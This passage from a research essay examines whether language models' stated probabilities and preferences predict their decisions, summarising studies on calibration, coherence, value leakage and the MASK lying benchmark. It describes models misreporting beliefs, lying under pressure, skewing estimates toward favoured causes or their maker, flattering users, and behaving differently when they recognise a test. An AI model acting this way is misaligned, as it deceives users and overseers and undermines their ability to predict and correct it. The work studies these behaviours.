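| Middle | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.50 |
| High | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.875 |

The observer doesn't know the model's real scores, so a program searches for any set of scores that makes the average rise at every step. The model fails only if no set works. A model that ruled out the disease more often when it gave the disease a higher probability would pass, because its choices would fit scores that reward wrong answers.

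If a model passes both tests, some near-rational agent that truly held the reported beliefs could have produced the same reports and choices. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only reports, choices and outcomes, and doesn't know the utilities, cannot establish more than this. They compare passing the tests to failing to refute the report, and say that a sophisticated agent could still be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

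A model could pass this test while lying, for example by always reporting half its real probability. It would pass because the halved numbers keep the patients in the same order and still differ wherever the real probabilities differ. An observer who had seen many of the model's decisions could learn to correct for the halving, but one who predicted decisions from the reports and the stated payoffs would expect too few diagnoses. A more capable model might recognise the test, choose actions that fit its false reports, and act on its real beliefs outside the test.

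The sufficiency test also requires the true outcomes. Nobody has these yet in a new environment, so the observer has to run the test in familiar settings and hope the result carries over.

### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two tasks used real records, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. The other two used statistical models that a paediatrics expert had built, for fever in children and for colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated every question five times. To get a decision, they asked the model whether it could make one and what it would choose if it had to, but they stated no payoffs.

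All 16 model-task pairs failed the sufficiency test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained one program to predict each patient's real condition from the model's report alone, and another to predict it from both the report and the decision. If the report were sufficient, adding the decision would not improve the prediction.

| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the decision (95% interval) | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
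|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3% to 8.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8% to 15.1%) | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2% to 13.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1% to 24.3%) | 2 of 4 |

The averages combine very different results across tasks and models. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 30% for Llama on diabetes, but by less than 1% for both GPT-5 settings on the same task. The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairings, including all four for heart disease. So every model's reports left something out, but often too little to help predict who was ill.

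Poor calibration does not explain the failures. The researchers adjusted the reports to match the true frequencies of disease, and all 16 pairings failed again. Such an adjustment gives all patients with the same original number the same new number, so it cannot restore information that the report left out.

Choices rose strictly with reports in nine of the 16 pairings. In six others, including all four models on diabetes, the evidence was compatible with choices that sometimes stayed flat. Only Llama's choices on fever clearly violated monotonicity. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Llama's decisions about crying infants followed its reports by the widest margin of any pairing, but by one measure they also contained the most information that the reports left out.

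### Predicting unseen decisions from one belief

The tests of Yamin and colleagues can show that a report is incomplete, but they don't measure how well an observer could predict decisions from it. Smolin and Wilder measure this directly. They treat every answer a model gives about a case as a noisy reading of one hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. When the model states a probability, the stated number varies around z. When it makes a choice between two actions, the probability that it acts follows

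logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z), and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. Each question has its own α and β. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, so this value of z is its actual decision threshold, whatever threshold its instructions gave.

A larger β makes the threshold sharper. If the threshold is 20% and β = 2, a model acts about 75% of the time when z is 30% and about 17% of the time when z is 10%. With β = 10, it acts more than 99% of the time when z is 30% and almost never when z is 10%. In the experiments, stronger models' choices came closer to a sharp threshold.

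Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in kidney screening, social-science forecasting and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. They asked each model 16 questions about each case. Three questions ask how likely the event is, with the answer given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One of these gives no rule for deciding. The other 12 present each of the four thresholds from the kidney example in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as the payoffs of a bet, and as how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

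They fitted α and β on some of the cases. For each new case, they hid all 13 decisions, inferred z from the three answers about likelihood, and predicted the decisions. They also predicted the answers about likelihood from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the hidden answers. Neither more flexible curves nor a second hidden variable improved the predictions. A single number could not have predicted so many answers if these models had responded to the wording of each question separately, as some critics suspect.

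Predicting behaviour in a new environment is harder, because the observer has no past decisions there from which to fit α and β. To test this, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate curves with one that uses the threshold τ implied by the instructions:

logit Pr(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here α and β are the same for every question. The researchers fitted them on two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third. They then did the same across domains, and finally changed the framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly by whether the model would act, and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation in its decisions. Less capable models were much harder to predict in an unfamiliar framing or domain than in a familiar one.

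In that analysis, the observer inferred z from other decisions by the same model. The most important case for belief reports is when the observer has only the answers about likelihood. Results there were similar, except that predictions for Werewolf were less accurate. The transfer is also narrower than one from the laboratory to the real world, because every domain used the same kinds of question and a choice between two options.

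An observer can rarely ask 15 other questions about every case, but for the best models, one stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder measure this power by how much more often than chance (50%) the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order. If all the other answers gave 90% and the stated probability alone gave 87%, the stated probability would recover 37 of the 40 points above chance, or 92.5%. For weaker models, the stated probability recovered well under 90%, and the inferred beliefs also predicted decisions less well.

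Weaker models also acted on different thresholds in different framings, while the strongest model stayed close to the instructed threshold in all three. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the same action when it was described differently with equivalent payoffs. Whether this is a mistake or an aversion to gambling, an observer who had fitted the model's real threshold for bets could still predict its choices. An observer who assumed the model followed the instructed threshold would expect it to accept bets that it declines. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief, but not necessarily as probabilities to which they then apply a stated rule.

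They also checked whether the inferred belief was sufficient. Once it was known, a capable model's decision added little information about the true outcome, with an average violation below 5% on their measure. Yamin and colleagues used a different measure, so the figures are not comparable. The result suggests that the model's other answers contain some of the information missing from a single report, and that asking several questions can recover it.

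### Coherent reports and useful reports

Many studies of belief reports examine whether a model's probabilities agree with one another, rather than whether they guide its decisions. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and the probability of a whole should equal the sum of the probabilities of its non-overlapping parts. Reports that obey all such rules are called coherent.

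A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti turns this into a single test. Suppose a model must buy and sell bets that pay 1 if they win, at prices equal to its stated probabilities. Its probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can combine those bets into a guaranteed profit, known as a Dutch book. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model put the chance that a stock would fall modestly the next day at 40.00%, that it would rise modestly at 38.33%, and that it would do one or the other at 81.67%. A trader could buy the first two bets for a total of 0.7833 and sell the third for 0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 0.0334.

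In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Among the 15 newer models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

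Coherence depended heavily on how the questions were asked. With GPT-OSS-120B, incoherence rose when the request included an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and almost disappeared when one question covered all 14 events. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue but often incoherent across separate ones. The more coherent answers may be a poor guide to behaviour, because a model that sees all its answers together can make them agree, while an agent at work may consider only one of the questions, surrounded by a lot of irrelevant text.

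The latest models can be coherent even across separate contexts. Potash tested seven of them on questions that depend on some hidden fact. In one item, several news sources disagree about whether a factory will close, and the reader must judge from its track record whether one of them is careful. Suppose that the source has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and that the chance of closure is 11.4% if it is and 37.4% if it isn't. The overall chance must then be

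0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the direct answer with the calculated one. The two differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Two of the other models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had equally large average discrepancies. Across rewordings of the questions, GLM's discrepancies mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over several wordings would shrink them. Gemini's tended to persist on the same items in every wording, so asking again would not remove them. In every model, the direct answers on incoherent items were two to five times as far from the truth as those on coherent items. An observer can therefore use incoherence to spot unreliable answers without knowing the truth.

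None of this shows whether a model acts on its reports. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their measure describes a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs in any meaningful sense. A model with perfectly coherent reports may choose its actions by other means, like the AI that repeats a textbook figure. Conversely, an observer could learn to predict a model's choices from incoherent reports. For example, if a model reported half its real probability for every event, its reports for an event and its opposite would add up to only 50%, but the observer could still learn how those reports relate to its choices.

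Yamin and colleagues found that a model's stated probabilities can be consistent with its decisions without being consistent with each other. They asked their models for the probability of a disease, and then for the probabilities needed to calculate it from some further detail about the patient. The direct and calculated answers usually disagreed by more than those of a simple statistical program, and the models that did well on the tests against decisions did not necessarily do well on this one.

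Coherence matters more when an observer has to calculate a belief from other reports. In the server example, an observer could multiply the agent's probability that last night's backup ran by its probability that the backup is intact if it ran. If the agent is incoherent, the result may differ from the probability it gives when asked directly whether an intact backup exists. Potash did not test which of the two a model acts on. It is safer to ask directly about the outcome the decision depends on.

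### Long tasks and reasons to lie

In the experiments of Yamin and colleagues and of Smolin and Wilder, the model reads a short description, considers an event that is either true or false, and makes one choice. Good results on such single questions may not carry over to an agent that clears a server, which takes many steps, each of which may depend on several uncertain facts, and learns more as it goes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares how models change their beliefs during a game with how they should under the rules of probability. It found that the match worsens over extended play, both for the beliefs models state and for those researchers infer from their internal states. For the inferred beliefs, the measure of agreement fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of simple games and by the third turn of more complex ones.

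The models also had no obvious reason to lie about a stranger's risk of kidney disease, or about their suspicions of a player in a finished game of Werewolf. The hospital AI that expects an honest answer to stop it from giving the treatment it prefers does have a reason to lie, so a high score on these tests does not show whether it would answer honestly.

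## Keeping beliefs apart from desires

A model can misreport its beliefs without intending to deceive. If the server agent wants a backup to exist, it may interpret the logs too favourably and say that one does. Belief reports are safest to use for prediction when they don't change with what the model wants or what is at stake, a condition called the separation of beliefs from desires. This condition is hard to check because a model's choice does not show how much of it came from belief and how much from desire.

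### One choice, many explanations

The threshold rule from the kidney example is simpler in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a belief of 50% means odds of 1 and a belief of 67% means odds of 2. An agent that cares only about the average result acts when

odds × (gain / loss) > 1

where the gain is what it wins if the event occurs and the loss is what it forfeits if not. Suppose one agent gives even odds that a backup exists, and cares twice as much about gaining space as about losing the records. Another agent gives odds of 2 and cares equally about both. The product is 2 for each of them, so both delete the folder.

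Changing the stakes does not distinguish the two agents. If the space becomes three times as valuable to each agent, both products rise to 6. If the loss becomes five times as bad, both fall to 0.4 and both agents keep the folder. Every such change multiplies the two products by the same factor, so the agents still make the same choices as each other.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, face this problem when they try to infer a medical model's preferences from its diagnoses. They ask the model for the probability of disease, treat the answer as its belief, and then calculate how much weight on each kind of misdiagnosis would best explain its decisions. Any systematic error in the reported belief distorts the calculated weights.

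### What the classical theories assume

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived beliefs from choices by attaching the same prize to different events. Suppose an agent can bet either that the backup exists or that a coin will land heads, and wins 10 points if it is right. If it prefers the first bet, it presumably thinks the backup is more likely than heads. One of Savage's axioms, often called prize independence, requires this preference to stay the same for any other prize the agent would like to win. If the agent switched to the coin when the prize rose to 1,000 points, we couldn't tell from its choices which event it thought was more likely.

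Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann made the measurement easier in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963) by adding gambles with known chances, such as a roulette wheel. If an agent is indifferent between winning a prize if a certain horse comes first and having a 30% chance of winning the same prize on the wheel, its probability that the horse comes first is 30%.

Both methods assume that a prize is worth the same whichever event occurs. Aumann questioned this in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Suppose the man thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, and he can choose to win $100 if she survives or $100 if a fair coin lands heads. He bets on her survival, because the money would mean little to him without her. An observer using Savage's method would conclude that he puts her chances above 50%.

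Economists call a person's utility state-dependent when the value he places on a prize depends on what else happens. Suppose a man gives his wife a 50% chance of surviving, and the prize is worth three times as much to him if she lives. He will bet like someone who gives her a 75% chance and values the prize equally either way. In general, the same choices result if one multiplies the probability of a state by any positive number, divides the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A language model's bets could mislead an observer in the same way. If the model has learned to avoid outcomes in which a patient dies, it may bet too little on a death it fully expects.

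Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without prizes. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions by how welcome the news of each would be, and the desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Here the split between belief and desire is usually not unique. Put desirability on a scale where news that the agent already knew has a value of 0. Then for any number c that keeps 1 + cD positive, one can replace every probability P and desirability D with

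P × (1 + cD) and D / (1 + cD)

and the ranking stays the same. For example, an agent might think a backup 50% likely, with a desirability of 1 if it exists and −1 if it doesn't. With c = 0.5, the same ranking fits an agent that thinks the backup 75% likely, with desirabilities of about 0.67 and −2. The split is unique only if desirability has no upper or lower limit. The philosopher James Joyce later removed the ambiguity by taking the agent's judgments about which propositions are likelier as separate evidence. An honest belief report is evidence of this kind.

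### An error that testing hides

An observer who works out a model's desires from its reports and choices may not notice if a report is wrong. Suppose a model cares equally about the gain and the loss, so it acts when it believes the odds exceed 1. During testing it reports half the odds it actually believes. The observer finds that it acts whenever the reported odds exceed 0.5, and concludes that it cares about the gain twice as much as the loss. This conclusion is false, but it predicts every decision in the tests.

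In a new environment, the model reports its true odds. The observer still expects it to act when the reported odds exceed 0.5, which now corresponds to a belief of 33%, but the model still acts only when its belief reaches 50%. The observer's prediction is therefore wrong whenever the model's belief is between 33% and 50%.

| True belief | True odds | Does the model act? | Odds reported in testing | Prediction in testing | Odds reported in new environment | Prediction in new environment |
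|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | no | 0.17 | no | 0.33 | no |
| 40% | 0.67 | no | 0.33 | no | 0.67 | yes (wrong) |
| 60% | 1.50 | yes | 0.75 | yes | 1.50 | yes |

If the model had kept halving its odds when it reported them, the observer would have made no mistakes. With a constant bias like this, the observer can predict the model's actions even if the stakes change by a known amount. If the gain triples, the model acts when the true odds are above 1/3, which it reports as 1/6. The observer gets the same reported threshold by dividing 0.5 by 3. The bias would still mislead someone who used the reports to forecast the outcome, or who retrained the model to care less about the gain.

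Bias in a model's reported beliefs leads to wrong predictions when the bias changes. Suppose a model reports its true odds multiplied by k in testing and by k′ in the new environment, and acts when its true odds exceed t. An observer who assumes the bias is unchanged will be wrong whenever the true odds lie between t × k/k′ and t. For example, if t is 1 and the model reports its odds accurately in testing but halves them later, the observer will be wrong when the true odds are between 1 and 2, or when the model's belief is between 50% and 67%. The observer will expect the model to hold back when it will in fact act, which is the worse mistake if the action is dangerous.

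An observer can look for such changes by estimating the threshold separately in several environments. If it differs between them, either the model's desires or its reporting has changed, although the choices and reports don't show which. If it stays the same, the bias may well be constant, at least in environments of that kind. Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted decisions across three domains with one fitted curve, which suggests that any bias in the best models was fairly stable in those domains.

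### How desires get into reports

People often examine unwelcome evidence closely and stop thinking once they reach a conclusion they like. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found something similar in language models. They asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In a note, they told the model that the user had a bet with a friend, and that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and a lower one to a bad cause. They swapped the causes in half of the cases. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the note, so a model that ignored the bet should have favoured the good cause about half the time.

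Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that helped the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million to help the good cause. It started at 54 million, called 48 million its honest answer, then moved to 41 million and finally 36 million. Models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate would not have helped the good cause.

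The bet may have changed what the models believed, or only what they said. If Claude came to believe 36 million, the report matches its belief and should predict what it does next in the same context. If it still believed 48 million, the report is misleading even in that context. In either case, an observer who asked for the estimate without mentioning the bet could mispredict the behaviour of a model that knows about the bet.

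Some other experiments are closer to ordinary use. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their maker, than in another AI company. GPT models showed no preference for their maker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The investment might have changed how the models understood the question, since one company's prospects can differ from the industry's. Betley and colleagues therefore also asked how likely it was that any company would reach artificial general intelligence with language models, quoting a sceptical tweet that tagged one company. The tag was irrelevant, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave higher probabilities when it named Anthropic.

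Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can also distort reports. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate agreement highly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that such training rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them. In a variant of the giraffe experiment, the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause. Sycophancy makes prediction harder because the user may not be there when the agent acts. An agent may say yes when an engineer asks "we do have a backup, don't we?" but later, working alone, rely on its own reading of the logs.

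A model may also choose an answer for its effect, with deliberate deception as an extreme case. In a milder case, it might overstate the risk that a mole is cancerous so that the patient sees a doctor. If it gives its real estimate when another program queries it, a threshold that an observer worked out from its conversations with patients will be wrong for its work with other software.

The bias is only sometimes visible in the model's written reasoning. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that they were adjusting their estimates to help the good cause, whereas Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. On average, the bias shrank when the researchers told models that they were being evaluated, and it often shrank greatly when the researchers gave Claude models the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat service. The observer in the halving example could not detect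 a bias that is smaller in tests than in use.

### Varying the stakes

One can test whether a model keeps its beliefs apart from its desires by holding the evidence fixed, varying what is at stake, and checking whether the reported belief changes. In their paper on belief reports, Yamin and colleagues did this by asking a model for the probability of a disease in two ways. One request simply asked for the probability, while the other added that they would score the answer by its squared difference from the truth. Under that rule, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its real belief, so an honest agent has no reason to change its answer.

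| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers (percentage points) | Root-mean-square difference between the two requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 |

If Llama's answers vary independently, chance alone would produce a difference of about √2 × 9.7 = 13.7 points, so the observed difference of 21.8 points suggests a real shift. On diabetes, its repeated answers varied by only 4 points, but mentioning the scoring rule moved them by 25 points. For the other three models, the difference was smaller than chance alone would produce if both kinds of answer varied equally.

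This test is mild because it changes only a stated scoring rule, so a model that skews its reports to protect patients or to favour its developer could still pass. In later work on revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues also stated the costs of a wrong diagnosis when asking for the probability. The costs they inferred from the model's decisions hardly changed, but reports made without mention of costs did better on the tests of whether beliefs guide decisions. This supports leaving the costs out, except when testing whether the model keeps its beliefs apart from its desires.

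Betley and colleagues apply the same test with stakes that some models seem to care about. Swapping the causes matters because mentioning 40 million could by itself pull an estimate towards that number. The stakes must also give no evidence about the answer. If a bookmaker offers long odds on a horse, a sensible agent may think the horse less likely to win without failing to separate belief from desire.

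GPT-5.6's reported estimates may have stayed the same because it kept them apart from its values, or because it cared little about where the donation went. The test is therefore more informative when other evidence suggests that the model wants one of the outcomes. It also covers only the stakes that a tester can set up, and a model in use may face larger ones.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

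LawZero wants to build a system without desires rather than measure how much desires distort a system's answers. Its proposed Scientist AI is built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls this predictor disinterested because it has no preference among the outcomes its predictions could bring about. It could forecast that an agent will lie, or that publishing a forecast will cause a panic, without trying to cause or prevent either.

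LawZero hopes to keep a predictor's beliefs apart from desires through what it calls consequence-invariant training, which aims only to remove inconsistencies from the predictor's probabilities. Developers would not use the effects of the predictor's answers in use to train it or to choose which version to keep. If it made patients happier by understating their risks, neither training nor selection would reward it for doing so. If a task calls for choosing actions, separate software that people can inspect would choose them, and the predictor would check its choices.

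If this worked, the predictor would have no desires that could affect its reports. But training that doesn't reward desires may still produce them. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a system trained for one objective can come to pursue a different one that served equally well during training. LawZero thinks preferences are highly unlikely to develop when training doesn't depend on consequences, but it also says current models may pick up human drives by imitating human text. A predictor that learns from such text would need a way to describe those drives without acquiring them.

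Some forecasts also make themselves true. If depositors trust the predictor, a forecast that their bank will fail could start a run, while a forecast that it will survive could keep them calm. Either forecast would be accurate once people heard it, so a commitment to accuracy does not determine which one to give, and the choice decides what happens to the bank. An operator could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but that answer might be wrong once people see it.

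The scheme also depends on the developers. If they compare several versions and keep the one whose forecasts led to the best results, they are selecting for consequences, even if the training method does not. Commercial pressure would make this hard to avoid.

A disinterested predictor would not make other agents easier to interpret, either. If an agent's record fits two world models, as in the hospital example, an honest predictor can only report that it is uncertain which treatment the agent will choose.

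### Asking a model what it wants

The simplest way to learn what a model wants is to ask it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked five leading models to compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and say which they preferred. The researchers then tested whether these preferences predicted the models' behaviour in separate contexts.

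The models' stated rankings of recipients predicted their advice very well. When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the ranking implied by the advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the stated ranking. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The advice question nearly restates the preference question, so these results provide little evidence about other kinds of behaviour.

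Slama and colleagues also told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they preferred, one tended to do the opposite, and two showed no relationship. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 of 9,427 questions. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences. If so, the preferences could matter more when the model isn't helping anyone.

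Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked more closely at effort. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, and estimated how much each model valued each outcome. These estimates correctly predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The winning entry would bring about an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing the prize.

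Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a clear effect on any task. The models could have written better, because entries written after a plain appeal to do their best won 76.8% of comparisons against entries without one. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. A preference can therefore predict which outcome a model picks without predicting how hard it will work for it. This may depend on the task, since in an exploratory experiment Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

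Broad values seem to be a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour than preferences between specific outcomes. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic. Each model then chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. For example, GPT-4o-mini said it disagreed with social power when the setting was health in Nigeria, but then chose the action that expressed it.

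Their alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo. These scores overstate the mismatch because they measure only how well the values a model rejected in its statements matched those it rejected in its choices. They ignore cases in which a model endorsed a value and chose the matching action. GPT-4o-mini's statements and choices conflicted in about 15% of cases. But if a model endorses most values and picks most of the matching actions, its statements and choices will often match even if they are unconnected. The models are also old now, and they only chose between descriptions of actions.

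Yamin and colleagues asked four models for the penalties that set their decision thresholds: how much worse it was to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm, and how bad it was to defer a diagnosis. They combined these answers with the models' reported beliefs to predict the diagnoses, then repeated the prediction using penalties inferred from the diagnoses.

| Model | Decisions matched using stated costs, general question | Decisions matched using stated costs, question about the case | Decisions matched using inferred costs |
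|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because they come from the same decisions they are used to match. Still, the stated costs of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a third of the decisions, which is worse than guessing at random among the three options. All the models overstated how much more heavily they weighed a missed illness than a false alarm, so an observer who believed them would expect them to diagnose illness at lower probabilities than they really required.

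Telling a model which costs to use helped only partly. Its decisions usually shifted in the direction those costs implied, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they shifted the wrong way.

Models' answers to direct questions can also be a poor guide to their behaviour in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers outside the game to predict final-round results, then compares the predictions with what happened. It uses the final round because the models had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently inaccurate for the model's own payoff.

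### When the answer depends on how one asks

Part of the gap between stated and actual preferences comes from how researchers measure it. If a model must choose between truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, it will name one, even if it has no settled preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" instead. They compared the resulting rankings of 16 values with the choices the models made in 3,000 dilemmas.

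At least 48% of each model's answers to the abstract questions were now neutral. When the researchers kept only the firm preferences, the rankings matched the choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few firm choices remained to rank the values.

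An agent at work usually can't answer "depends", because doing nothing is also a choice. To predict what such an agent will do, it makes sense to let it be neutral when asked about its values but to observe what it does when it must choose. If it says its preference depends on the case, the observer has to ask about that case or go without a prediction. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to its ranking, and it moved Claude models' choices further from theirs.

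Preferences inferred from choices also shift with the setting. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money between themselves and another player. Most models favoured an equal split, and showed a stronger dislike of inequality than people in similar experiments. When the researchers hid the social side of the task, the models' choices moved towards maximising the payoff. An observer who had inferred a taste for fairness from the first version would have mispredicted the models' choices in the second.

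Giving a model factual information can change what it appears to want. Yamin and colleagues gave models the true probability of disease and predicted how much their decisions would improve, assuming that their costs stayed the same. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When the researchers let the costs change to match those implied by the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Models that were given the probability deferred less often, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Costs inferred from decisions made without a stated probability may therefore be wrong for an agent that has read one in a report.

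## When the report is a lie

A model's desires can distort its reports unintentionally, but a model that lies says something it does not believe. To show that a model lied, researchers need to know both what it said and what it believed. They can read the statement in the transcript, but they have to infer the belief from other things the model says or does.

### Asking with and without pressure

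The best-known test for lying is to ask a model about the same fact twice, once when it has a reason to lie and once when it does not. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie.

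People wrote the 1,500 examples in the test. In one, the model plays a member of Joe Biden's campaign staff, and a voter on the phone asks whether Biden kept his promise to cancel $10,000 of student debt per person. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers record what the model says under pressure, which here means what it tells the voter.
2. They ask about the same fact three times in a neutral setting. For a yes-or-no question they also ask two related questions, whose answers should fit the first. If the answers vary or conflict, they conclude that the model has no belief on the matter.
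3. Another language model works out which position each answer takes, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model lied.

Comparing the belief with the facts gives a separate measure of accuracy. Ren and colleagues also checked the procedure by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated results in 86.4% of cases.

*The MASK Benchmark*, published in March 2025, found that lying was common. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models compared was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). According to a summary of the paper, instructing models to be honest improved honesty by about 12%,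 and adjusting their internal activations improved it by about 14% in some cases.

Later models did much better. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *MASK* page uses 500 unpublished examples and gives each model an honesty score, the percentage of examples in which it does not lie. In September 2025, the top score was 96.1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 when it reasoned before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3 without such reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 60.1. Developers still use the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a section on a version of the test called MASK-Rectified, and xAI corrected its MASK result five days after the card's release date.

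Not every new model improved. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9% of cases, although the company's own limit was 50%. xAI replied that this was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. But a coding agent that lies is more of a concern than a chatbot that lies for anyone trying to predict behaviour from belief reports, because the agent also takes actions.

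The score is the percentage of cases in which a model did not lie, so it includes cases where the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Scale AI puts such evasive or inconsistent cases at about 25% to 35% for most models. If they make up 30% of the cases for a model that scores 95, it told the truth in only 65%. *Smarter models lie less* objects that a model could therefore raise its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent, and adds that a sufficiently capable model could recognise a fictional scenario and pretend to be honest. Evasion harms predictions less than lying does, because the observer at least knows that there is no report to rely on.

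The test also misses a lie that the model tells in both settings. The hospital AI from the earlier example, which hides its real expectations so that nobody stops it from giving treatment 0, would have the same reason to hide them when someone asks in a neutral tone. It would give the same false numbers each time, and the test would count it as honest. MASK detects a lie only if removing the pressure also removes the reason for lying.

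### Can anyone tell what a model believes?

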